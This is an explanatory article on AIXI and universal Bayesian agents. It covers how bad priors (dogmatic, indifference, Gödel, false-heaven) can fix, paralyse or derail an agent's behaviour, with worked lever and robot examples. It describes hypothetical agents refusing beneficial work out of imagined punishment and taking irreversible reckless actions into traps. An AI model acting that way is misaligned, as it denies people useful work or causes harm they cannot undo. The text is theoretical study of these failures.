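# Dogmatic and misspecified priors in universal Bayesian agents such as AIXI

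## How a universal Bayesian agent forms beliefs and chooses actions

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent acting in an unknown world. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting any computable sequence from its beginning, with sequential decision theory, a method for choosing actions by their expected long-run payoff. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a weight to every computable world. It updates these weights as evidence comes in and takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the worlds by weight. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can run it, but it serves as a standard of comparison. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, still treat it as a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven systems.

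A prior can give every computable world some probability and still ruin the agent's behaviour. Under the dogmatic prior, for example, the agent follows an arbitrary policy because it expects to be punished for deviating, so it never tests whether the punishment is real. Researchers have proposed several corrections, including a penalty on actions that make some states of the world unreachable. It is an open question whether such a penalty repairs a bad prior or only replaces one arbitrary bias with another.

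### Actions, histories and value

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

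A policy, written π, is a rule that maps each history to the agent's next action. An environment, written ν, is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the agent's actions. The definition doesn't limit how far back this dependence can reach, so the percept at step 1,000 may depend on what the agent did at step 3. Most work on reinforcement learning makes the much narrower assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the last observation and the last action. An agent in a small Markov decision process passes through the same states many times and can learn from repetition. In the general setting, the state is the whole history, which never repeats, so the agent can't learn by returning to the same state.

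A sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, so the agent discounts: it gives later rewards less weight. Under geometric discounting each step counts for a fixed fraction γ of the step before. The value of a policy in an environment is the expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

V = expected value of (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. A policy that earns reward 1 forever has value 1. With γ = 0.9, the next ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. The agent's effective horizon is the number of steps that carry all but some small share of the weight. It stays constant under geometric discounting and grows with time under some other schemes, which affects how much value the agent loses by making a mistake.

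An optimal policy for an environment has the highest attainable value after every history. If the agent knew its environment, it would only need to compute such a policy.

### The prior, the mixture and the reference machine

AIXI does not know which environment it is in. Its prior covers every computable environment, as well as environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. Some environments in this larger class leave part of the probability unassigned. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) suggest interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but add that their argument does not depend on this interpretation.

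A universal prior w gives every environment in the class a weight above zero, and the weights add up to at most 1. The first condition matters because an environment that starts with zero weight stays at zero under Bayesian updating, whatever the agent observes, even if it is the true environment.

The prior turns the whole class into a single environment, the mixture:

ξ = Σ w(ν)ν

The probability of a sequence of percepts under the mixture ξ is the sum of its probabilities under each environment ν, weighted by w(ν). This mixture represents the agent's beliefs about its world.

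Hutter's weights favour simple environments. Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν on some chosen universal Turing machine, that is, a machine that can simulate every other. AIXI's prior is then

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

so that each further bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program with about one in a million. The chosen machine is the reference machine. It has to be fixed in advance, because a program is short or long only relative to a machine, much as a task may take one line in one programming language and fifty in another.

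AIXI is the policy optimal in ξ. (If two actions tie, more than one policy is optimal, and the definition allows any of them.) Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) presents the calculation as a tree of possible futures. The agent takes the maximum over its actions at each point where it acts, and the ξ-weighted average over percepts at each point where the environment responds. Since each branch includes the percepts seen along the way, the plan accounts for what the agent would learn by following it.

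A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected value under the agent's own mixture, and AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent can score higher than AIXI if intelligence is measured by expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. This is true by definition because the measure and the agent use the same weights. It does not show how well AIXI does in the one environment it inhabits.

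### Learning in a case with two environments

An invented example shows how the weights change. An agent can pull lever α or lever β, and it considers only two environments. Lever β always gives a reward of 1/2 in both environments. Lever α always gives a reward of 1 in the generous environment, but in the stingy one it gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The agent starts with weight 1/2 on each environment.

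Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it. Suppose the agent pulls α and receives 1. The generous environment assigned this probability 1, the stingy one 1/4, and the mixture 5/8, so the generous environment's weight rises from 1/2 to 4/5. A second 1 from α raises it to 16/17, or about 0.94. A single 0 from α would reduce it to zero permanently, because the generous environment assigns that outcome probability 0. Pulling β leaves the weights unchanged, since both environments predict the same reward.

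The value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, under the current weights. With γ = 0.9, the plan "pull α until it first pays 0, then pull β forever" is worth 1 in the generous environment and about 0.47 in the stingy one, so it is worth about 0.73 at even weights. Pulling β forever is worth 0.5, so the agent tries α. As Leike points out, a Bayes-optimal agent explores whenever it estimates that exploring is worthwhile.

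### Why the choice of machine is mild for prediction

Solomonoff's predictor uses the same kind of mixture but takes no actions. It watches a sequence of symbols and at each step guesses the symbol that the mixture makes most probable. If a program of n bits generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most n errors, ever. Leike gives a short argument for this:

1. The mixture gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^(−n), however long the sequence runs, because the generating program alone contributes that much.
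2. When the predictor guesses wrong, the wrong symbol looked at least as probable as the right one, so the right one had a probability of at most 1/2.
3. Each error therefore at least halves the probability that the mixture gives to the true sequence so far. That probability starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−n), so there is room for n halvings.

A similar result holds for random sources. When a computable source μ generates binary symbols, the mixture and μ each assign a probability to the next symbol. Hutter, following Solomonoff, bounds the expected squared difference between these probabilities, summed over all time, by about 0.35 × K(μ), up to a constant. Because the sum is finite, its terms must shrink to zero, so the mixture's forecasts converge to those of μ.

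Any universal machine can run programs written for another with a translator in front of them. If the translator takes c bits, no shortest program grows by more than c bits, and c depends on the two machines, not on the sequence. This is the invariance theorem, and it implies that changing the reference machine shifts the error bound by at most a constant. With a program of 1,000 bits and a translator of 10,000 bits, the predictor might make 11,000 errors instead of 1,000 before it stops making errors.

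The constant can be large. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large, and Leike concludes that no guarantee over a fixed period can hold for every machine. But even a terrible choice of machine causes only finitely many extra errors, so the predictor eventually recovers.

### What changes when the agent acts

The halving argument works because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it finds out when a guess was wrong. But an agent sees only the result of the action it takes, so it may never get evidence against a false belief about an action it hasn't taken.

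In 2007 Hutter still wrote that AIXI "(slightly) depends" on the choice of universal machine. He showed that the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities for the actions the agent takes, and remarked that the actions are "pure spectators" in the proof. But he also acknowledged that no active agent can have a loss bound like the predictor's, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter stated that no invariance theorem is known for AIXI.

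What does carry over is on-policy convergence. Let μ be the true environment, with a prior weight above zero, and let the agent follow any policy π. Then, with probability 1,

(value of π in ξ) − (value of π in μ) → 0

as the history grows. The proof has three steps. The mixture gives every event at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, so nothing that can really happen is impossible in the agent's eyes. A theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 then makes the two forecasts of the entire future merge: the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. Finally, value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, and two forecasts cannot disagree about such an expectation by more than that largest gap.

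So the agent learns the value of its own policy, but the theorem does not guarantee that this policy is good or that the agent learns the value of policies it doesn't follow. In the two-lever example, suppose the agent starts with a weight of 0.03 on the generous environment instead of 1/2. It now estimates the value of trying α until it fails at about 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 it gets from β, so it pulls β forever. Its estimate for β is exactly right. Its estimate for pulling α forever stays at about 0.27 because no percept ever contradicts it, even though the true value in the generous environment is 1.

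An agent that kept trying every action would learn the consequences of all of them, because its policy would include every action. Whether it could do this without losing too much reward depends on the environment.

### Traps and ergodic environments

An action is irreversible if it makes some previously reachable state permanently unreachable. A trap is a part of the environment that the agent cannot leave and where only low reward is attainable. Irreversible actions do not always lead to traps, because they can also confine the agent to a part of the environment where high reward is attainable.

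Leike uses a pair of environments from Hutter to show that a single action can permanently determine an agent's reward. In the first environment, action α leads to hell (reward 0 forever) and action β leads to heaven (reward 1 forever). In the second, the two are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes first, it ends up in hell in one of the two environments. Its regret there after m steps, meaning the reward it has forgone compared with the best policy in hindsight, is m. Better learning doesn't help, because the agent can tell the environments apart only after it has taken the irreversible action. An agent that considers only these two environments therefore chooses on its prior alone, even if the weights are as close as 0.51 and 0.49.

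Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes such cases by assuming that every mistake can be undone. One such assumption is that the environment is an ergodic Markov decision process, meaning that the expected time to get from any state to any other is finite under every policy. A weaker condition, which Leike calls weakly communicating, requires only that for any two states some policy leads from one to the other in finite expected time. A maze without one-way doors meets the weaker condition but is not ergodic, since an agent that stays in one corner never reaches the rest of the maze.

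Undoing a mistake still takes time, and how much value the agent loses in that time depends on the discounting. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves badly up to step t and then switches to the optimal policy loses less and less value from its earlier behavior as t grows. Weakly communicating processes with finitely many states have this property when the effective horizon grows without limit. They generally lack it under geometric discounting, because the effective horizon stays fixed while recovery takes just as long at later steps.

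The Bayesian agent has a strong guarantee when there are no traps. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter called a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its value approaches the best attainable value in every environment of the class as the horizon grows. He proved that if a class has a self-optimizing policy, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is also self-optimizing, and that ergodic Markov decision processes form such a class. AIXI's class is far wider and includes the heaven-and-hell pair. No single policy can do well in both of those environments, so no policy is self-optimizing for AIXI's class, and the theorem does not give AIXI this guarantee.

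## The dogmatic prior: how fear of an untested punishment fixes behaviour

In the two-lever example, an agent that underestimated the better lever never got evidence about it. Leike and Hutter showed that the same lack of evidence can fix an agent's entire behaviour. For any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. AIXI obeys because it expects permanent punishment for doing anything else. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic, by analogy with an ideology that people follow for fear of hell.

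By the theorem, for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is a second universal mixture ξ′ in which the next action of π is the only optimal action whenever the agent has followed π so far and the value of π in ξ is greater than ε.

### Building the prior

The proof uses an artificial environment, ν, with two rules:

1. While every action matches π, ν gives each percept the same probability as ξ does.
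2. From the first action that differs from π, ν returns an empty observation and reward 0 at every step, whatever the agent does.

A program for ν must check at each step whether the agent's action matches π, so π has to be computable. The rest of ν is a copy of ξ. A program can approximate ξ from below, so a program can also approximate ν from below, which means ν belongs to AIXI's class.

The new mixture gives ν a large share of the weight and keeps a small share for ξ:

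ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The new prior is still a universal mixture. It multiplies every environment's old weight by ε/2 and then adds ½ to the weight of ν, so every environment the old prior allowed still has positive weight, and the weights sum to at most 1 if ε ≤ 1. With ε = 0.1, the weight of an environment with a 10-bit program drops from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. Changing the reference machine can produce the same prior, and programs for the old machine then need only a few extra bits.

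### Why experience does not weaken the belief

Let h be a history in which the agent has followed π at every step. Bayes' rule gives the agent's belief in ν after h:

½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

The two sides are equal because the environments ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent can see while it follows π, so ν(h) = ξ(h). With ε = 0.1, the agent's belief in ν is 10/11, or about 91%, and its belief in ξ is 1/11. These beliefs stay the same for as long as the agent follows π.

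The agent otherwise learns normally. Its beliefs about the consequences of π change with experience exactly as they would under ξ, because ν copies ξ's forecasts at every step.

The agent could test its belief in ν in a single step. If it departs from π, ν allows only one percept, the empty observation with reward 0. Any other percept would permanently reduce the weight of ν to zero.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a related case in which experience strengthens an agent's false belief that it is safe. Suppose the true environment carries some risk of death, and the agent also considers a safe environment that produces the same percepts without the risk. Each step the agent survives is evidence for the safe environment. Only its death would be evidence for the risky one, and it can't learn from its own death. If the risk is 1% per step, 1,000 steps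 of survival multiply the odds in favour of the safe environment by about 23,000. Under the dogmatic prior, by contrast, the agent's belief in the punishment stays the same.

### Why departing looks worthless

The value of a policy in ξ′ is the average of its values in ν and ξ, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. If the agent keeps following π, both environments give it the same expected reward, so π has the same value in ξ′ as in ξ. By assumption, this value is more than ε.

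If the agent departs, ν gives it nothing. In ξ it can get at most 1, the value of heaven. Therefore

value of departing ≤ (1/(1 + ε)) × 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε) < ε

With ε = 0.1, departing from π is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent therefore obeys π whenever it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. The margin is usually much wider, because the bound of 1/11 assumes that the agent would go to heaven if ν were false. If it expects only 0.5 from the best alternative in ξ, departing is worth about 0.045.

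This calculation accounts for what the agent would learn by departing, because the bound holds for every plan that begins with a departure, including plans that use the next percept to choose later actions. Departing would reveal whether ν is true, but if it is, the agent would learn this too late to avoid the punishment. Given its beliefs, the agent reasons correctly when it declines a test that it expects to end in a permanent loss of reward.

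Leike later revised the proof because the original needs a class of environments that contains its own mixture. In the revised proof, each environment has a punishing twin, which copies the environment while the agent follows π and gives reward 0 forever after any departure. A fraction 1 − ε of each environment's weight moves to its twin. The agent's observations while following π are the same in an environment and its twin, so with ε = 0.1 its belief that it faces a punishing twin stays at 90%, and departing from π is worth at most 0.1.

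Four environments are enough to build this prior in the two-lever example. Let π be the policy of always pulling β, which pays 1/2. The generous and stingy environments keep a weight of 0.05 each, and each has a twin with weight 0.45 in which the first pull of α leads to hell. Adding the twins cuts the value of trying α until it fails from about 0.73 to a tenth of that, about 0.07. This is less than 1/2, so the agent pulls β forever.

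Leike and Hutter note that the result applies to Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in general, not just to AIXI with its enormous class of environments, if the designer may reweight the prior freely. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, also presents the dogmatic prior as a weakness of the general Bayes-optimal agent.

### Lazy agents and imaginary traps

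Suppose that π is to do nothing. A robot with this policy sends no commands to its motors, and its supervisor gives it a reward of 0.2 per step because it breaks nothing. It could get 0.9 per step by cleaning the floor. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, however, the robot values cleaning at no more than 0.9/11, or about 0.08, so it stays still. The robot is lazy in the sense that it keeps to a poor policy because departing from it doesn't look worthwhile. It may even know that cleaning would yield 0.9 per step if there were no punishment.

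Leike and Hutter point out that if an agent's intelligence is measured by its expected reward over all environments, the environments can be weighted by a dogmatic prior under which doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

The punishment can also apply to a single action. Let ν copy ξ until the agent opens a certain door, and then give reward 0 forever. The same calculation applies, because no observation made with the door closed can distinguish ν from ξ. The agent can still take any other action, and it will look for the best plan that leaves the door closed. If that plan is worth more than 0.1, the agent never opens the door.

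In the real environment, the door may lead to an empty cupboard. The agent is then trap-fearing, meaning that it avoids a harmless action as if it led to a trap. If the door leads to a real trap instead, the same prior protects the agent. The agent's experience is identical in both cases, so it can't learn whether its caution is justified.

### Bandits, loops and bad predictions

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between several levers, called arms, each with a fixed distribution of rewards. Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep pulling any arm whose expected reward is above zero. The better the arm, the less probable the agent has to consider the punishment. If it assigns probability p to the punishing environment, switching to another arm is worth at most 1 − p, so it will keep pulling an arm that pays 0.5 if p exceeds 50%. For an arm that pays 0.02,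 p has to exceed 98%.

When rewards are random, a long unlucky run on the favoured arm can lower the agent's forecast for that arm until departing looks better. A smaller ε makes this less likely.

The same problem occurs in Markov decision processes. Even in a maze with no traps, an agent can go around the same loop forever if the loop provides some reward and the prior gives high probability to any other route leading to hell.

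Sequence prediction gives the sharpest contrast with the results on Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose the agent guesses one bit at a time and receives reward 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Let π be a policy that is right on every third bit and wrong on the others. A π-dogmatic AIXI follows π and gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. With γ = 0.9, the value of π stays well above 0.1, varying between about 0.30 and 0.37 depending on how soon the next right guess is due.

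*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* observes that the reward reveals the correct bit to the agent after every guess, because with only two possible symbols, a reward of 0 means that the other one was right. An agent that has learned the sequence can therefore foresee that its next guess will be wrong, but it makes the guess anyway. Solomonoff's predictor would output the bit it considers most probable. The dogmatic agent also has to consider what might happen if it outputs that bit, which it never tests.

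### Copying any policy in any environment

Under the theorem, the agent may stop following π once it expects no more than ε from it. For a given policy and discounting scheme, however, a suitable prior can keep the agent following π for as long as the rewards still matter. Leike and Hutter prove as a corollary that for any computable policy π and any ε above zero, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value, measured from the start, differs from π's by less than ε in every environment, including those that no program can compute.

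The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a number of steps k such that all later steps together carry less than ε of the total weight. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, 22 steps are enough.
2. Consider all possible histories of up to k steps. There are only finitely many, because the agent has finitely many actions and percepts. After each of them, the value of π in ξ is still above zero, since ξ never rules out a future with some reward. So there is a positive number δ smaller than all of these values.
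3. Build the dogmatic prior with δ in place of ε. For the first k steps, the agent always expects more than δ from π, so it copies π exactly.
4. After k steps the agent may do something else, but the remaining rewards can change the value by less than ε.

δ may be extremely small, in which case the agent's belief in hell is close to certainty. With the figures in step 1, the agent would still follow π even after 22 consecutive rewards of 0.

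A second corollary concerns agents with a finite lifetime, which ignore all rewards after some fixed step m. For every policy π, there is a universal prior, chosen to suit π, under which π's action is the only optimal one throughout the agent's life. The policy doesn't have to be computable, because a finite table can list all its actions up to step m.

Whatever such an agent does is the uniquely optimal choice under some universal prior, so requiring it to be Bayes-optimal under one of these priors does not restrict its behaviour. A designer could use this to hold an agent to a trusted policy, but the construction works just as well for a harmful one.

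### When the agent breaks out

AIXI departs from a dogmatic policy π only if it expects very little from continuing. The expected value of continuing must fall below ε, and an alternative must also look better. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the best alternative has an expected value of 0.5 under ξ, AIXI continues with π until the expected value of continuing falls below about 0.045.

Suppose a supervisor wants to free the agent and gives it no reward while it follows π. If the true environment has positive weight, on-policy convergence implies that the agent's forecast for π approaches 0. But the mixture ξ also contains an environment that matches the true one while the agent follows π and leads to heaven after a departure. The agent's experience cannot rule out this environment, just as it cannot rule out hell. The estimated value of departing therefore stays above some small positive value,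 and the forecast for π eventually drops below it.

This may take a very long time if ε is tiny. An occasional accidental reward could also keep the agent's forecast just high enough for it to continue.

A single departure ends the influence of ν on the agent's actions. If the next percept contains any reward or observation, ν is ruled out immediately. If the percept is empty and the reward is 0, the agent's belief in ν rises, but every action is now worth 0 in ν, so only ξ affects which action the agent prefers. In both cases, the agent then behaves as an ordinary AIXI with the mixture ξ would after the same history.

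### A one-step horizon in sequence prediction

The threat of hell depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it has a constant horizon of one step. With that horizon, it cares only about the next reward, so the threat of losing later rewards does not affect it.

For example, suppose π is the predictor that is right on every third bit, the agent has learned the sequence, and π is about to guess wrong. With a one-step horizon, following π is worth about 0, while the opposite guess is worth about 1/11 because it earns a reward of 1 unless ν is true. The agent makes the opposite guess and receives the reward, which refutes ν.

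An agent that gives equal weight to the next two rewards also stops following π. It does so when π is about to make two wrong guesses in a row, because it then expects no reward from obeying. If the agent instead gives equal weight to the next three rewards, fear of the punishment keeps it on π, because one of the next three guesses is always right and following π is therefore worth 1/3.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a general bound for the one-step case. If the shortest program for the sequence has n bits, the agent makes at most 2ⁿ errors, up to a constant factor, because each error rules out at least one misleading program of roughly n bits or fewer, and there are about 2ⁿ of these. For a 10-bit program this allows about 1,000 errors, compared with at most 10 for Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter suspected that a much better bound exists but could not prove it.

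A one-step horizon also removes the incentive to explore, so it is not a general remedy. Hutter illustrates this with an agent that tries to find the smaller of two numbers. Each number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the agent can look at one of them at each step. It looks at the first and finds a 2. The expected value of the other number is 2.5, so an agent that cares only about the next result keeps looking at the first number forever. It never takes the single look that would show whether the other number is 1.

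### Ergodic environments with a growing horizon

A more general exception is for agents that consider only ergodic Markov decision processes and whose effective horizon grows without limit. Hutter's self-optimizing theorem covers these agents, whatever positive weights the prior gives to the environments. His paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* requires only that some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, which is a weaker sense of "ergodic" than the one defined earlier.

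The proof relies on an agent being able to explore such an environment from scratch while losing only a limited share of the reward. Hutter describes a policy that acts at random for a while, estimates the probabilities of transitions between states, and then follows the best policy according to these estimates. With a lifetime of m steps, the random phase lasts about m^(2/3) steps. For a million steps this is about 10,000, or 1% of the total. Averaged over the lifetime, both the reward lost during the random phase and the loss from inaccurate estimates shrink in proportion to m^(−1/3). Since this policy does well in every environment of the class, the self-optimizing theorem implies that the Bayes-optimal policy does too.

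A dogmatic prior doesn't fit into this class of ergodic environments. Its punishing environment contains a hell that the agent can never leave, so no policy can keep returning to the other states. A prior over the class therefore gives that environment no weight. The prior may still include environments with a long punishment if the agent can eventually escape it.

The growing horizon deals with these long punishments. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, the rewards that follow a 22-step punishment carry less than 10% of the total weight, so the punishment is almost as bad as hell for the agent. Leike notes that when the effective horizon is bounded, as it is here, a dogmatic prior can lock in a Bayesian agent even if the agent considers only ergodic processes with finitely many states.

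One scheme that meets Hutter's condition gives the reward at step k a weight of 1/k². At step k, about half of the remaining weight lies within the next k steps. After 10,000 steps, the agent therefore looks thousands of steps ahead, and a punishment of 22 steps reduces its weighted future reward very little. As the horizon grows, the agent can risk longer and longer punishments to find out whether they are real.

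The exception depends on which environments the agent considers, so an ergodic true environment is not enough. For example, an agent that considers only bandit problems, which are a special case of ergodic Markov decision processes, will learn to choose the best arm if its horizon grows. AIXI can face the same bandit problem and still keep pulling a bad arm, because its class also includes environments in which pulling any other arm leads to hell.

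## Priors that make the agent indifferent, inert or reckless

The dogmatic prior keeps the agent on one policy by making it expect punishment for any departure. Leike and Hutter also construct the indifference prior, a universal prior under which every policy looks equally good to the agent.

### The indifference prior

The construction applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary reference machine and build a second machine that scrambles the agent's first m actions. A program for the new machine consists of a string s of m bits, followed by a program p for the old machine. At each step, the new machine combines the agent's action with the next bit of s using exclusive or (xor) and passes the result to p. A 0 in s leaves the action as it is, and a 1 swaps it for the other action.

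Leike and Hutter get a prior from this machine by feeding it random bits as its program. The probability of a sequence of percepts is the chance that such a program produces it. This definition of the mixture is closely related to the one based on shortest programs. Since the first m bits form the scrambling string s, all values of s are equally likely.

With m = 2, there are four scrambling strings. The table shows which pair of actions reaches p in each case.

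| Agent's actions | s = 00 | s = 01 | s = 10 | s = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 01 | 01 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 00 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 |

Every row contains each pair exactly once. Whatever the agent does, p receives 00, 01, 10 or 11 with probability 1/4 each. If e is a sequence of two percepts and a is the agent's pair of actions, then

ξ′(e given a) = ¼ [ξ(e given 00) + ξ(e given 01) + ξ(e given 10) + ξ(e given 11)]

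The agent's own actions do not appear on the right-hand side, so it expects the same rewards from every policy. These are the rewards an agent acting at random would expect under the old mixture ξ. The same argument works for any m. With three or more actions, the machine numbers them and uses modular addition instead of xor.

Every policy is therefore Bayes-optimal, so the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. If it breaks them by taking the first action on its list, it will take that action m times in a row.

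Experience doesn't remove the agent's indifference. Suppose m is 1,000 and the agent has spent 500 steps on two levers, one of which has always given a reward of 1 and the other 0. At step 501, it still expects the same reward from both. It can explain the past rewards by a lucky run of scrambling bits, but the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the earlier ones were. It can also explain them by a fixed sequence of rewards that doesn't depend on its actions. Neither explanation gives it a reason to prefer one lever.

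Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and its design depends on the agent's lifetime.

If the agent lives longer than m steps, the theorem no longer holds, because the machine passes on every action after step m unchanged. But the agent still has no preference among its first m actions, since the averaging also removes their influence on later percepts. With m = 1,000, a tie-break at step 3 could send the agent into a trap, and from step 1,001 it would choose carefully among whatever options remained.

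### The Gödel prior and AIXItl

AIXItl is a computable variant of AIXI. Hutter designed it to perform at least as well as any agent that stays within certain limits of time and program length and can be verified by a short enough proof. Leike shows that one choice of reference machine prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

The candidates are programs that output two things at each step: an action and a number. The number is meant to be a lower bound on the value of the program's policy from that point on. AIXItl would be easy to mislead if it trusted these numbers, since a useless program could always output 1. It therefore accepts a program only if it finds a proof that the program never overstates its value. Its procedure is as follows:

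1. Start with an empty set of accepted programs.
2. Go through all proofs up to a fixed length in some formal system. If a proof establishes that a program of at most l bits never overstates its value, add the program to the set.
3. At each step of the agent's life, run every accepted program for at most t steps of computation, and take the action that comes with the highest number.

Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem implies that Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for proofs about the natural numbers, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Leike uses this result to build a fault into the reference machine.

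Let q be a program that lists the consequences of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that q never halts. The new reference machine runs q for k steps before it answers at the agent's step k. If q has halted, the machine outputs 2 as the value. Otherwise it does what the old machine would do.

Values never exceed 1, so any program that outputs 2 as its value overstates it. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that if q ever halts, every program overstates its value. If it could also prove that some program never overstates its value, it could prove that q never halts, which it cannot. Step 2 therefore never adds anything to the set, however large the limits on time, program length and proof length.

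Even a program that always outputs 0 fails the test. It would be trivially reliable on the old machine, but on the new one its reliability depends on q. For any single k, running q for k steps is enough to prove in Peano arithmetic that the two machines agree, but the proof of reliability has to cover all future steps at once.

With no accepted programs, AIXItl has no action to output. An engineer could give it a default action, but it would then take that action forever.

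The word "prior" is slightly misleading here. Because q never halts, the two machines always produce the same output and assign the same weight to every environment. AIXI therefore behaves identically on both, and only the search for proofs fails. A stronger formal system could prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent and so avoid the failure on this particular machine, but Leike's construction works against any system that cannot prove its own consistency.

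Leike concludes that the formal system gives AIXItl another way to fail, in addition to its vulnerability to the indifference and dogmatic priors. He prefers a simpler approximation that uses no proofs and improves its answer with more computing time. Unlike AIXItl, this approximation converges to AIXI in the limit under any reference machine.

### Heaven or hell on the first action

A prior can also make the agent too willing to act. Leike and Hutter describe an environment ν in which action α leads to heaven and action β leads to hell, and combine it with an ordinary universal mixture:

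ξ′ = 0.999ν + 0.001ξ

As with the dogmatic prior, the combination is still a universal mixture, so a designer can give almost all the weight to any single environment in AIXI's class.

Under ξ′, any policy that starts with α has a value above 0.999 and any policy that starts with β has a value below 0.001, so the agent takes α. If the true environment is the reverse of ν, the agent goes to hell on its first step, before it has received any percepts. Leike and Hutter use the example for another purpose, to show that there can be a wide gap in the intelligence scores of deterministic policies. Under this prior, no deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

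A similar construction can rig an intelligence test against AIXI. The test gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which the first action AIXI would take under its ordinary prior leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while a policy that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

An agent that used the same weights as its prior would reject whatever AIXI considered best. For example, if AIXI had two possible first actions and chose not to step off a ledge, this agent would step off.

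### A false promise of heaven

In these examples, the agent acts before it has any experience. A constructed example, which mirrors the dogmatic prior and is not from Leike and Hutter, shows that an agent can still choose recklessly after gaining experience.

A robot works in a building with a hatch in the floor. Let η be an environment that copies the ordinary mixture ξ in every respect except one: if the robot enters the hatch at step 1,000, it receives reward 1 forever. The robot's prior gives weight 0.9 to η and shares out the rest as ξ does:

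ξ″ = 0.9η + 0.1ξ

During the first 999 steps, η and ξ give the same probability to everything the robot sees. Its belief in η therefore stays at 90%, just as a dogmatic agent's belief in the punishment stays constant while it obeys. Suppose the robot has meanwhile learned to earn 0.8 per step by cleaning. At step 1,000 it compares two options:

- Entering the hatch is worth at least 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, even if ξ predicts no reward at all inside.
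- Staying out is worth about 0.8, because η and ξ agree about what happens outside.

The robot enters the hatch, which in fact opens onto a shaft with no way out and no reward.

A warning sign on the hatch would not have stopped the robot. Reading the sign lowers ξ's forecast for the inside of the shaft, but η and ξ gave the sign the same probability, so it is no evidence against η. So the robot can understand the warning and still expect at least 0.9 from ignoring it.

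Under the dogmatic prior, if the agent assigns probability p to an action leading to hell, the action's value is at most 1 − p. Here, the agent assigns probability p to an action leading to heaven, so the action's value is at least p. A high enough p can make the agent choose the action however bad it really is, whereas under the dogmatic prior it rules the action out however good it really is.

### Why the agent tests its hopes but not its fears

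An agent that falsely expects hell behind a door never opens it and so never discovers its error, whereas an agent that falsely expects heaven there opens the door and learns that it was wrong. The robot in the shaft receives a reward of 0 on its first step. η gave this probability zero, so the weight of η drops to zero at once.

This correction helps more if the robot can get out. Suppose it can climb back up at step 1,001 and loses two rewards of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, these two steps carry 19% of the weight, so the mistake reduces its value at step 1,000 from 0.8 to about 0.65. The robot then goes back to cleaning and never again enters the hatch in the hope of heaven. If the shaft has no exit, its value falls to 0 and stays there, although its beliefs about the hatch are now correct.

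A false fear can keep the robot from opening a door to a room where it would earn 0.9 per step instead of 0.8. The robot then loses 0.1 per step for as long as the fear lasts, which may be forever, but it keeps what it has and can still open the door if its designers later correct its prior. False hope does less harm than false fear when every action is reversible, because the agent soon recovers, but it can do much more harm when the environment contains traps. Several researchers have proposed making agents deliberately try everything as a correction, but such agents face the same danger.

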